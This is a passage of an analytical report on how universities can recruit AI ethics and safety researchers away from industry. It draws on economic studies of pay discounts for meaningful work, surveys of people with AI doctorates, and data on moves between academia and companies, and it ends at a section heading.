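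Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab brings in technologists to build software in the public interest, which resembles the work engineers already do. An AI ethics centre could copy this, for example by hiring engineers to build tools that test public services for bias. These engineers wouldn't need many publications, and the centre wouldn't need to persuade a department to give them tenure. But they would still need good salaries and some prospect of promotion, which universities have often failed to give their technical staff.

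### Joint appointments

A researcher with a joint appointment doesn't have to choose between a university and a company. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, became head of Facebook's AI research in 2013 and kept his professorship at New York University. Some professors spend only 10 to 20 percent of their time at a company, while others work there almost full-time. By the time CSET wrote, new arrangements tended to be almost full-time at the company.

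Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros criticized these arrangements in a 2018 essay, *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*. They were most concerned about professors who give most of their working week to a company. They argued that such professors can't do their university job properly, so students get less supervision and colleagues have to teach courses and sit on committees in their place.

There is some evidence that students suffer when a professor leaves altogether. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after tenured AI professors departed, students at their universities, especially doctoral students, founded fewer start-ups. The effect was larger when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked university. Start-ups are a narrow measure of the effect on students, and the study concerns departures, but having a professor away four days a week may have a similar effect.

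Defenders of joint appointments can reply that the university might otherwise lose the professor altogether. Hinton's half-time arrangement with Google was surely better for his graduate students at Toronto than a full resignation would have been. People who move between universities and industry also bring back knowledge. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wants "industry-experienced, industry-hardened scholars" to return to universities for part of their careers. The practice may also be less common than its critics fear, because the Computing Research Association had recorded no significant rise in professors going part-time by 2020.

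Recht and his co-authors are right about the worst arrangements, but they object mostly to how professors divide their time, and a university can limit that. For example, the rules for an earlier round of Turing fellowships required the university to employ the fellow for all the time committed to the fellowship, and the fellowship had to be the fellow's "main identity". Companies could be partners but not hosts, according to UKRI.

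Someone who spends four days a week at the university and one at a frontier AI company could be an excellent recruit for a technical safety group, because they could supervise students and still see how the newest models behave. An ethics centre has to be more careful. If its best-known critic of Google also works for Google one day a week, dividing their time more strictly between the two jobs won't make the criticism more believable.

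## How much pay researchers will give up for meaningful work

Even a well-designed university post usually pays less than a company job. Some researchers will take it anyway because they like the rest of the job, and economists have tried to estimate how much pay people will give up for work they like.

They call the amount a compensating differential: the pay a worker gives up for a job that is better in other ways, or gains for one that is worse. A researcher should accept a university post if

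university pay + money value of its other advantages ≥ company pay

Suppose a company offers a researcher $200,000 a year and a university offers $130,000. The researcher should take the university job only if they would give up at least $70,000 a year to choose their own research topics.

A university can make up for lower pay only with advantages the company doesn't offer, and companies rarely offer things such as tenure or the freedom to call for a ban on a company's product. A researcher who values safety work at $60,000 a year but could do equally good safety work at Anthropic would get that benefit from either job, so it gives them no reason to accept lower pay at the university. A researcher can therefore care enormously about a mission and still be unwilling to take a pay cut to join a university.

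In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach distinguish the market compensating differential from the extra pay a given person would require. Imagine ten scientists, two of whom don't care about publishing and eight of whom would want $40,000 a year to give it up. If only two jobs forbid publishing, employers can fill them with the two who don't care and pay nothing extra. An employer filling a third such job would have to pay the extra $40,000. The market figure depends on the last person employers need to attract, and a centre with two vacancies needs only the two people most willing to come.

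### Stern's biologists

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern measured compensating differentials by comparing different job offers to the same person. Comparing the salaries of different scientists in jobs with and without some benefit can give the wrong answer, because the best scientists may get more money and more freedom. If a biologist has one offer from a company that allows publication and another from a company that doesn't, the biologist's talent can't explain the difference in salary.

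Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a long-term job. The main sample was 66 people who had 164 job offers in total, according to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015). For each offer, Stern recorded the base salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged publication, and whether the biologist could continue their postdoctoral research.

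When Stern compared offers across different people, the more science-friendly employers paid slightly more, though the difference could have been chance. When he compared offers made to the same person, those employers paid less. One of the main estimates was −0.19 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a discount of about 17 percent (1 − e^(−0.19)). Williams describes it as 20 percent, and Sanders and Schneier quote the same figure. That slightly overstates the discount, but with only 66 people, the estimate was too imprecise for three percentage points to matter much.

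Stern found similar results when he left out academic offers, so the discount didn't arise just because universities pay less. The biologists accepted lower pay to take part in open science, above all by publishing. Stern didn't measure whether they thought one employer's work did more good than another's. He also used base salary, while AI companies pay largely in shares. Someone who would give up 17 percent of a $100,000 base salary might feel differently about giving up 17 percent of a $2 million package.

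Some of the biologists may have accepted less money to improve their later job prospects. Williams points out that publications help a scientist get the next job, so even someone who doesn't particularly value open science might take a pay cut to keep publishing. This probably applies to AI too. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. For some junior researchers, a university job that lets them publish may be a route to a better company job.

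The discount could also understate how much scientists value openness. In Stern's model, openness also earns the employer something, perhaps because its staff keep up better with outside research. If the scientist can bargain for a share of that gain, the discount equals the value of openness to the scientist minus that share. Suppose openness is worth $30,000 to the scientist and earns the employer an extra $20,000, and the scientist gets half of the employer's gain. The open job then pays $20,000 less than a closed one, although the scientist would have given up $30,000.

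### The price of choosing a topic

What an ethics or safety centre offers is closer to freedom to choose a topic than to the chance to publish. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein modelled this freedom in 2008, and Williams covers their model in the slides for the same lecture. In the model, academics choose their own approach, while a company can order its scientists to follow the most profitable one. Scientists dislike such orders, so the company has to pay them extra. The extra pay equals the chance that the company and the scientist will prefer different approaches, multiplied by how much the scientist would mind following the company's.

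If a researcher would mind constant disagreement with a company over what to study as much as losing $80,000 a year, but expects to disagree only half the time, the company must offer $40,000 more than a university. If the company wants exactly the research the person would have chosen, it needn't pay extra.

This fits two of the best-known safety researchers to have made such a move. David Duvenaud went back to Toronto to study a problem with no obvious use in a company's products, while Anca Dragan wanted to make the most advanced models safer, which Google also wanted. Both presumably value their freedom, but Dragan would have had to give up less of it at Google. A centre should therefore find it easier to recruit people whose questions a company would not fund.

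The model assumes, based on Stern's result, that scientists value creative control, and it shows what would follow. It doesn't provide a new estimate of what that freedom is worth to them.

### How much scientists differ

Researchers vary widely around the average discount. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering about to look for jobs. Some would have refused to give up publishing for almost any salary. But among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would have given it up without any extra pay.

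*The Price of Silence*, by the same two researchers, uses a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists to put a price on publishing. The researchers asked each scientist for the lowest salary they would accept for each of several industrial research jobs that differed only in how much the scientist could publish. A few seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

Students who wanted recognition from other scientists, or wanted to contribute to society, put a higher price on publishing, while those who cared more about money put a lower price on it. The students who wanted to contribute to society are the ones an ethics centre should care about, and it's encouraging that the salaries they asked for reflected that motive.

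Sauermann and Roach found that students at top institutions, and those who rated their own ability highly, wanted more money to give up publishing. These students were also more expensive to hire even when the job allowed publishing, so a university can't count on hiring them cheaply by letting them publish. For example, one student might ask for $180,000 with the right to publish and $220,000 without it, while another asks for $120,000 and $130,000. The first gives up four times as much pay to publish but still costs the university $60,000 more.

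A recruit's reasons for wanting to publish could also affect how long they stay. Sauermann and Roach suggest that someone who takes less pay mainly to build a reputation may later demand a higher salary or leave. If they are right, it would help a centre to find out at interview whether an applicant wants to publish because the results matter or to impress future employers such as Google.

### Experiments on purpose and pay

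None of this research directly measures how much pay people will give up for meaningful work. Experiments can, because the experimenter can keep the job and pay the same and change only what workers know about the employer.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, hired people online for short jobs and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. On Elance, a site for freelancers, workers who were told this information bid 44 percent less for the same job. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where most tasks take a few minutes, the effect was marginal on average, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

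A 44 percent discount would be enough to bring many AI researchers back to universities, but they may be less willing to accept it than Elance freelancers, whose typical job was worth hundreds of dollars. At that discount, a freelancer loses $132 once on a $300 job, while a researcher with a $300,000 salary loses $132,000 every year and may have children and a mortgage.

Burbano also surveyed workers in the Mechanical Turk experiment and found some evidence that they took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. Workers have reason to worry about this when an unknown company offers them work online. An engineer at OpenAI already knows that the salary will arrive, so a university's good intentions would matter less to them in this respect.

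Hedblom, Hickman and List ran an experiment with more than 1,100 job seekers, reported in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*. Advertising the work as socially oriented attracted 25 percent more applicants, about as many as a 36 percent pay rise would have. The people it attracted also worked faster and better. This approach could help a centre that wants more applicants, but the centre could still lose the one it wants to a company.

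Hedblom and colleagues found that purpose and higher pay worked better together than either alone. This suggests that the appeal to purpose that Sanders and Schneier recommend would work better if universities also raised salaries.

Purpose seems to affect mainly people who already care about it. In *Mission, Motivation, and the Active Decision to Work for a Social Cause*, experimenters randomly assigned some of 246 short-term workers to a charitable or a commercial job. The charitable job improved performance only among people with a prosocial attitude. Workers who had chosen the charitable job outperformed those assigned to it by about half a standard deviation. If this carries over to research, a centre that attracts only a few people may at least get hard-working ones.

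Employers can take advantage of people who will accept less pay for meaningful work. In three laboratory experiments described in *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, participants worked harder when their effort raised money for charity. Some participants played employers, and those who didn't care much about the charity responded by offering lower rates of pay. A university that knows its postdocs love their work faces the same temptation to pay them less.

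These experiments involved small tasks or short jobs, and none of the participants had to turn down a career at a frontier AI company. The staff who gave up pay packages worth millions to join Britain's AI Security Institute faced something like that choice, but we can't tell how unusual they are without knowing how many people turned the institute down.

### What people with AI doctorates say they want

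CSET surveyed 254 people with AI doctorates about what they wanted from a job, in the same survey that found more interest in academic jobs than in large companies. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020, *Career Preferences of AI Talent*) emailed 2,325 people, mostly recent graduates of 20 leading American programmes, between November 2019 and January 2020. Only 11 percent completed the survey.

The survey probably overstated interest in academic jobs. Universities employed 54 percent of the respondents, but CSET's separate study of graduates' CVs found only 34 percent working in academia. Since respondents tended to favour the sector they were already in, those in a more representative sample might well have ranked large companies first.

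Respondents found a typical academic job unattractive only in its salary and benefits. They particularly liked its colleagues, its technical challenges and the freedom to pursue their own interests. These were also among the things they cared about most, and 64 to 70 percent called each one extremely important. Large companies scored best on pay, data and computing power. Each respondent rated only two types of employer, so the ratings of academia come from about 100 people.

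This suggests that universities already offer much of what AI researchers say they want. But social impact ranked lower. About half of the respondents called it extremely important when they imagined an attractive job, and it seemed to matter less when they chose their first job after the doctorate.

Part of that drop may come from how Aiken and colleagues asked the questions. Respondents could call every feature of an imagined job extremely important, but they could choose only five considerations that had influenced their real decision. The second question is still more useful for a centre, since taking a job always means giving something up. Location became more prominent in real decisions, with 63 percent choosing it, but a centre in Oxford or Berkeley can do little about where it is.

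*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results from a survey that asked 524 AI researchers what would affect a move to another country. Ninety-one percent chose professional opportunities, but most also chose lifestyle, politics and personal relationships. A British centre trying to hire someone from California will also have to persuade that person's family.

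Answers in the CSET survey also differed by citizenship. Among Americans, 42 percent said social impact had influenced their first job decision and 41 percent said salary had. Among foreign graduates working in the United States, 61 percent chose salary and 44 percent chose immigration concerns, which no American did. According to Akcigit and colleagues, 55 percent of the AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 were born abroad. Many will have become citizens since, but for those who haven't, help with a visa may do more to recruit them than appeals to the centre's mission.

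In a small survey, students were less willing to take a job in a field than to volunteer in it. In *The Effect of Civic Knowledge and Attitudes on CS Student Work Preferences*, Knutas and Petersen (2019) asked 148 students in an introductory computing course at the University of Toronto about technology that helps citizens deal with government. Sixty-eight percent agreed at least slightly that they would volunteer their skills to work on it, but only 51 percent would work for a non-profit that developed it. Knutas and Petersen had no data on the reasons, but they suspected that students expected lower pay or less interesting technology. Most of the students were in their first year and may not have thought much about jobs.

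The CSET survey is also almost seven years old, and predates both ChatGPT and the 2025 bidding for AI researchers. Someone who cared more about colleagues than salary when offered $200,000 might have changed their mind when offered $2 million.

### A worked example

Stern's discount can be compared with the pay cut an AI researcher would take to move from industry to a university. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left for industry got a 63 percent pay rise. At that rate, a researcher earning $100,000 at a university would earn $163,000 at a company, and returning to the university would mean a cut of $63,000, or about 39 percent.

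If the researcher will take 20 percent less to publish, they would accept $130,400, which leaves the university $30,400 short. With Stern's exact figure of 17 percent, they would want about $134,800, and the university would be $34,800 short. The right to publish therefore makes up for about half of the pay cut, or slightly less.

The university could close the rest of the gap with money or with something else the researcher values, such as tenure, doctoral students or control over the research topic. If a centre prefers to use money, a $6 million endowment might produce $300,000 a year, enough to cover the shortfall for eight or nine such researchers.

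Repeating the calculation with the pay of different groups gives less hopeful results for the highest earners. The averages in this table cover 2011 to 2021, while the figures for the highest earners are from 2021. All are in 2015 dollars.

| Group | Industry pay | Academic pay | Pay cut | Share of the cut covered by a 20 percent discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, average | $113,000 | $77,000 | 32% | 63% |
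| Men, average | $158,000 | $93,000 | 41% | 49% |
| Top 10 percent | $517,300 | $185,700 | 64% | 31% |
| Top 1 percent | $1.94 million | $392,000 | 80% | 25% |

Someone at the bottom of industry's top 1 percent who accepted a 20 percent pay cut would still want about $1.55 million a year. The university would need to find almost $1.2 million more a year, or convince the person that its other advantages were worth that much. A few people who are already rich may think so, but a centre can't plan its hiring around them.

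The same calculation gives a very different result for other scientists. Akcigit and colleagues found that moving to industry raised pay by only 23 percent across all fields, so going back would mean a cut of about 19 percent. Stern's discount is almost that large. In much of science, then, the right to publish may be enough to make up for lower university pay, and university leaders who have hired biologists may expect too much from the same offer in AI.

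The example is rough because Akcigit and colleagues measured what happened to people who left universities, not people who returned. Someone with ten years of promotions at Google would face a bigger cut than someone who left a university last year. Stern's biologists may also be a poor comparison for company engineers. They had all stayed in academic research for a postdoc, so they probably liked publishing more than most.

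### Who is still at a company

An average discount can also mislead a centre because people have already chosen where to work. Suppose 100 new PhDs can all choose between the $100,000 university job and the $163,000 company job. The 30 who value academic life at more than $63,000 a year stay, and the other 70 leave. If a centre later offers those 70 the same university job at the same salary, none of them will take it, because everyone who would have accepted is already at a university.

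Economists call this sorting. Because of it, a survey of all AI researchers, or of a sample with too many academics, will make hiring from companies look easier for a centre than it is. A university that surveys its own staff will have the same problem, because they are the people most likely to say that freedom makes up for lower pay.

Researchers begin sorting themselves between academia and industry before they apply for jobs. Roach and Sauermann followed 854 doctoral students at 39 American universities, in a study covered by Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers*. At the start, 80 percent were interested in an academic career, but a third of those had lost interest entirely by the time they were close to finishing. A centre that waits until students' final year to tell them about its work will miss many who were once interested in academia.

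Real sorting is never as neat as in the example. Some of the 70 would have stayed in academia but never got an offer, because there are so few permanent posts. Others have since paid off their debts, or no longer believe in the mission that drew them to a company. People who went to Anthropic or Google DeepMind to work on safety may have loved academic life but thought they could do more good at a company. A centre could win some of them back if it convinced them that the most useful work was now outside industry.

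Many company researchers still have academic tastes. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* matched a survey of scientists and engineers in industrial research with their papers and patents. Those who cared most about intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society produced more original and influential patents. They seem like ideal recruits for a centre, but their employers have good reason to offer them more pay or freedom if they threaten to leave.

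### An experiment that could settle the question

Stern's study of biologists and Burbano's study of freelancers don't show what share of AI researchers would take a 39 percent pay cut for meaningful work. A choice experiment, in which researchers pick one job from each of several imaginary pairs, could give a much better estimate. *Mission of the company, prosocial attitudes and job preferences* (Non, Rohde and colleagues, 2019) has already used this method to study company missions.

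The participants should be people with a real choice, such as researchers at AI companies and new PhDs with company offers. The sample should include enough ethics researchers and enough safety researchers to analyse the two groups separately. Each person might see 12 pairs of jobs that differ in pay, purpose, freedom to publish, control over the topic, computing power and length of contract.

A study that asks researchers to choose between imaginary jobs would have to vary the type of employer independently of the purpose of the work. Some of the jobs should involve safety research at a company, and some should involve ordinary machine learning at a university. Otherwise, it would be impossible to tell whether someone chose a university job for the mission, the tenure or the campus. If people valued safety work just as much at a company, advertising it would give universities no advantage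 over companies that also offer it.

The analysis could give each job a score:

score = *b* × ln(pay) + *m* × purpose + *f* × freedom + …

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and purpose equals 1 if the job has the mission and 0 if it doesn't. The higher a job's score relative to the other's, the more often people should choose it. The largest pay cut that someone would accept for the mission is then 1 − e^(−*m*/*b*). If *b* were 2 and *m* were 0.5, this would be about 22 percent. The researchers should estimate both the average of *m* and how it varies from person to person, since a centre with two vacancies needs to know whether 2 percent or 20 percent of people would accept the full cut.

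All of these choices would still be hypothetical, so someone who turned down $400,000 would give up no real money. Burbano notes that people's answers to hypothetical questions don't always match what they do, especially when the question is about doing good.

Centres could use Stern's method to check the answers against real decisions. Each centre would ask everyone it offered a job what other offers they had, what those offers paid and which job they took. The people who turned the centre down would matter most, and centres would have to promise them confidentiality to get honest answers. One centre makes too few offers to collect enough cases quickly. But if 20 centres each reported on four people in a year, and most of those people had at least one other offer, the centres would soon have as many cases as Stern did.

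## How many AI researchers move between companies and universities

Centres don't yet pool records of the offers they make, but economists have tracked AI researchers from job to job. Most of this research counts people leaving universities. Far fewer seem to move from companies to universities, though more do than talk of a brain drain might suggest.

### Leaving universities

The share of AI researchers in the United States who worked in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019, according to the payroll study by Akcigit and colleagues. Over the study period, the number in universities grew from about 3,800 to 12,000, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500.

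The 68 percent also includes people who no longer do research. Akcigit and colleagues count someone as a researcher from their first paper onwards, so a person who published as a student and now writes ordinary software still counts. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27 to 32 percent.

The transition rate, the share of academic researchers who move to work outside universities in a given period, is a better measure of departures. It rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent a year during the 2010s and early 2020s. Most of the people leaving were young. In 2021 the rate was 6.6 percent for researchers under 40 and about 1.1 percent for older ones.

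At the latest rate, about 34 of every 1,000 academics leave for industry each year. About 70 percent of those who left stayed in industry for the next five years. At that rate, about 24 of the 34 would stay and at most ten would return to a university in that time.

The true number is probably lower, because Akcigit and colleagues don't say where the other 30 percent went. Some may have retired, moved abroad or become self-employed, and American payroll records wouldn't include them. The records stop in 2021, so the 70 percent figure comes mostly from people who left before the recent boom. Someone who joined a frontier company in 2024 might be more likely to stay because of unvested shares, or less likely because they have already made enough money.

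If 3.4 percent of 12,000 academics leave each year, that is about 400 people. Even if the whole missing 30 percent eventually went back, about 120 researchers from each year's group would return, spread across all the country's universities, and most of them would not work on ethics or safety.

Academics who left universities account for less than half of the growth in industry's AI researchers. If 3.4 percent of 12,000 academics had left for industry every year for 20 years, about 8,200 people would have moved, but industry gained 19,000. The rate and the number of academics are both deliberate overestimates for most of the period, so the real contribution was smaller. Many of the other researchers probably joined a company straight from their studies or published their first paper there. A university that wants more AI researchers may gain more by competing for new graduates than by trying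 to stop professors from leaving.

Academics can also work for a company without leaving their university. Between 2001 and 2016, 9.9 percent of academic AI researchers had a second job outside academia, and between 2017 and 2021, 11.5 percent did. The transition rate doesn't include these researchers as long as their university job pays more.

### Who leaves

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry. Using a statistical model based on nearly seven million papers, they estimated that a very highly cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times as likely to leave for industry within a year as someone with ten years' experience and average citations. Sanders and Schneier repeat this figure in an essay reposted on Schneier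 on Security.

The comparison is between two very different groups and doesn't show how many people in either group left. If an average researcher ten years into a career had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaving in the next year, a young star would have a 1 in 50 chance, and 98 percent of young stars would still be at their universities a year later. The hundredfold difference also combines the effects of career stage and citations. Akcigit and colleagues found only a sixfold difference between researchers under and over 40, but they included everyone in each age group, not just the extremes.

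The evidence is mixed on whether universities lose their most productive researchers to industry. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, researchers who left for industry had been publishing about 2.1 papers a year, compared with 3.4 for those who moved to another university. But Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who went to six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) had published more before moving than people who were about to start tenure-track posts.

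The two results are compatible. Akcigit and colleagues include people who left for a hospital or a small start-up, and they compare leavers with academics who changed universities, some of whom were probably well established. The six companies can be choosier than most employers, and new tenure-track professors are early in their careers. A centre competing with Google will probably be competing for unusually productive people.

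Having a conference paper accepted can also lead men and women to different employers. In Miserocchi and colleagues' comparison of accepted and rejected authors, acceptance raised male students' and postdocs' chances of working at one of the six companies by 9.4 percentage points after three years, but did not raise their chances of having a tenure-track job. For female students and postdocs, it raised the chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 percentage points within one to two years and had no lasting effect on their chances of working at the companies.

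Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities may have been trying harder to hire women. If so, the result is encouraging, because it means universities can recruit some of these people when they try. But the study had only 728 women in this group, and some may have preferred academia anyway.

In earlier work, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin tracked AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. Their data is useful history, but it leaves out postdocs and new PhDs, whom companies now recruit in large numbers, and it can't show how many people a university could attract from industry.

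### Where new PhDs go

Recent figures on new PhDs are better for universities than most of the debate suggests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. The table shows where new AI PhDs went in four of the years it covers, as percentages of the graduates who took jobs in the three sectors listed.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share | Academic share |
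|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% | 47% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 72% | 26% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% | 22% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% | 33% |

If graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else are included, 62.75 percent of the 2024 graduates went to industry and 31.59 percent to academia. An earlier edition of the index gave 65.7 and 23.7 percent for 2019. Whether or not they are included, academia's share rose by seven or eight percentage points in five years but was still well below its 2010 level.

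According to Stanford HAI's counts, the number of graduates going to industry has been almost flat since 2022, but industry's share has fallen from 77 to 65 percent. Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went to academia, eight to industry and six to government. Stanford HAI is therefore slightly off when it says in its summary that industry's share has stayed flat and that all the growth has gone to academia.

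Stanford HAI thinks these figures challenge the idea of a brain drain. They do challenge the claim that hardly any new AI PhDs want a university job, but they can't show whether those who took one will still be there in five years, or why academia gained. More graduates may have preferred universities, or technology companies may have hired fewer people after 2022. The 2024 graduates also found jobs before the American government cut research funding in 2025.

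Stanford HAI doesn't separate tenure-track posts from fixed-term ones, and the 145 probably include many postdocs. Miserocchi and colleagues found that 47 percent of computer scientists who finished a PhD in 2020 were in academia three years later, but only 15 percent were on the tenure track. If the same ratio applied to the 145, about 46 of them would have a tenure-track job.

The proportion in academia used to be higher. Of those who finished in 2005, 61 percent were in academia after three years and 26 percent were on the tenure track. Over the same period, the share working at the six large companies rose from 5 to 11 percent. The change was slightly larger among graduates of the top 50 departments, so weaker candidates failing to get academic jobs can't fully explain it.

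The extra postdocs are an opportunity for an ethics or safety centre. Many will have to look for another job within two or three years, and they will still have recent publications and some idea of academic life. A centre that offers them a longer contract may find them easier to recruit than people who have spent several years at a company. If it can't, the growth in academia may only delay their move to industry.

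### Moving from companies to universities

Miserocchi and colleagues also measured moves into universities. They matched about 150,000 authors of computer science papers from around the world to online professional profiles, then checked where each person worked each year from 2000 to 2023. The table gives their average yearly rates. Multiplying each rate by that group's number of yearly records gives a rough count of the moves.

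| Move | Yearly rate | Approximate moves |
|---|---|---|
| From a university to any company | 5.9% | 27,700 |
| From a university to one of the six large companies | 0.64% | 3,000 |
| From another company to a university | 1.7% | 11,300 |
| From one of the six large companies to a university | 0.56% | 600 |

In total, there were about 12,000 moves into universities and almost 28,000 out of them, or 43 in for every 100 out. An older study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), also found AI researchers moving in both directions, with more going to industry than coming back. So hiring from companies is a normal part of university recruitment in computing.

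Universities find it much harder to hire from the six largest companies. For every person who moved from one of the six to a university, five moved the other way. In a typical year, between five and six of every 1,000 researchers at these companies went to a university, compared with about 17 of every 1,000 at other companies. Higher pay and greater computing power would both explain the difference, but it isn't possible to tell from these rates which mattered more. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the six, so their staff are counted with those of thousands of other companies, and any pattern specific to the two would be hard to detect.

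These rates are not directly comparable with Akcigit and colleagues' 3.4 percent because Miserocchi and colleagues included all of computer science and relied on what people put on their profiles. Someone with both a university job and a company job could appear to have moved just by changing which one they listed as their main job. About 14 percent of academics were also listed in neither sector a year later, so some moves may be missing.

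The jobs in the table range from postdocs to professorships, and a company researcher who takes a one-year university post counts the same as one who gets tenure. But only 56 percent of the people in the study reported a PhD, and it is very hard to become a professor without one. The rate for people a centre could appoint to a senior post may therefore be higher than the table suggests.

Some people who move from companies to universities joined a company straight after their degree and took their first university job years later. That helps to explain how 43 people can move into universities for every 100 who leave, even though Akcigit and colleagues' figures imply that no more than 30 percent of leavers return within five years. It also suggests that centres should look beyond former academics when they recruit.

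Company researchers who publish are more likely to move to a university. At the six large companies, researchers who published an AI paper in a given year were about 0.34 percentage points more likely to be at a university the next year. That difference is small in absolute terms but large relative to the average chance of 0.56 percent. For a paper in another area of computer science, the difference was 0.53 points, nearly as large as the average chance itself.

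Someone planning to return to academia has a good reason to publish first, so this doesn't prove that publishing causes people to move. It would still help a centre decide whom to approach, because a company researcher with a paper at this year's conferences is a better prospect than one who last published in 2021. But larger companies look for the same people. Among researchers at other companies, publishing an AI paper was associated with an increase of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of joining one of the six, about three times the increase for joining a university.

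### Publishing after a move

Researchers who leave universities for industry soon have less work to show a university hiring committee. Akcigit and colleagues found that, compared with researchers who moved between universities, those who left for industry had about 25 percent lower output in the year of the move, 49 percent lower a year later, 59 percent after two years and 65 percent after three.

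A researcher who was publishing 2.1 papers a year, the average for leavers, would have published about eight papers over those four years by staying at a university and keeping up that rate. After moving to a company, the same researcher would publish about four, with less than one in the final year. Some of the early papers would probably describe work finished before the move.

A committee that counts papers will therefore prefer a candidate who never left academia over an equally good researcher who did. It may also have a practical reason, since new professors need grants and the people who award them look at publications too. The problem gets worse the longer a researcher stays in industry. Someone who returns after a year has perhaps one or two fewer papers, which a centre could reasonably ignore. After five years, the committee would have to judge most of the person's recent work in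 some other way.

Patents are one possible measure of a researcher's work in industry, but most researchers would have few to show. Akcigit and colleagues found that patenting rose by 530 percent after a move to industry, but only from 0.06 patents a year to about 0.4. Patents are also weak evidence of whether someone could run a research group on fairness or deception in AI models.

Five years after joining one of the six large companies, researchers published 57 percent fewer papers than people who had started tenure-track jobs, according to Miserocchi and colleagues. The gap was 46 percent for AI papers and 65 percent for other computer science papers. A safety centre that judges candidates mainly on AI research will therefore see a smaller gap than a department that counts all publications.

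Studies disagree about whether the papers researchers still publish after moving to industry get better or worse. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies became relatively more likely to write AI papers among the most-cited 10%, but less likely to do so in other areas of computer science. The studies covered different groups, so both findings could be right. A hiring committee would learn more from reading a candidate's three best papers than from either study's averages.

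### Ethics and safety researchers

None of these studies separates AI ethics or safety researchers from the rest. Miserocchi and colleagues only break their results down by area of computer science. Outside AI, some of the largest falls in publishing were in security, robotics and the study of how people use computers. They worry that this leaves fewer independent researchers to check whether robots behave safely. They also suspect that work on bias and fairness suffers when researchers go to industry, and plan to test this.

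Ethics and safety researchers could easily move between companies and universities at different rates from the average computer scientist. Safety researchers may be more willing to take a pay cut, or more convinced that their work has to happen inside a company. Ethics researchers may get fewer company offers, and employers may be quicker to cut their jobs. We can't tell from the computer science average which of these effects is strongest.

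The usual division between universities and industry also fits this group poorly. Akcigit and colleagues count non-profits as industry, so a researcher who moves from OpenAI to METR doesn't count as changing sector. A useful study would need at least four categories: universities, companies, governments and non-profits.

Researchers could build such a study largely from existing sources. They could identify ethics researchers through papers at conferences such as FAccT, and safety researchers by using a language model to classify papers at the main machine-learning conferences, the method used in the 2026 count of safety papers. They could then match the authors to professional profiles and record each person's employer and type of job every year. The profiles would also show whether people who came from companies had worked at a university before, and whether they stayed.

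Philosophers and lawyers who publish in books and journals would need a separate search. Company staff who publish nothing would need another, perhaps of the names listed in companies' reports about their models. Leaving these staff out would make company researchers look more academic than they are.

If companies employed 300 safety researchers, between two and five of them would move to a university in a typical year at the rates Miserocchi and colleagues found. With so few moves, a study would have to combine many years of data to tell whether safety researchers move more often than other computer scientists.

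Centres could get a quicker answer by recording where each new researcher worked before, the type of post they took, and whether they were still at a university two and five years later. If 20 centres each hired one safety researcher from a company in the same year, the total would be at least four times the number expected from the average rates for those 300 people.

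## Where people go when they leave company ethics and safety teams

In the well-documented cases since 2020, only a few of the people who left companies on principle went to universities. This is discouraging for universities, because if a sense of purpose can attract researchers, these people should be the easiest to hire. They have shown that money alone won't keep them at a company, and many of them worked on the questions that academic centres study.

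### Google and the DAIR institute

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, such as the energy they use and the prejudices they pick up from their training text. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google refused them. In December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her.

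The paper came out anyway. One of its authors, Emily Bender, was a professor at the University of Washington and didn't need Google's permission to sign it. Some of the Google authors took their names off, and Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a non-profit, in December 2021, although a university would have been an obvious next step for someone with a Stanford doctorate and a long list of influential papers. She told The Washington Post that none of the existing incentive structures suited the work she wanted to do. DAIR began with $3.7 million from foundations, less than half of what Stanford asks for a single endowed professorship.

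Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the same Google team, joined DAIR in 2022 after publishing a farewell essay about racism at the company. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. All three had strong academic records, and none of them took a university job.

### Teams that companies closed in 2022 and 2023

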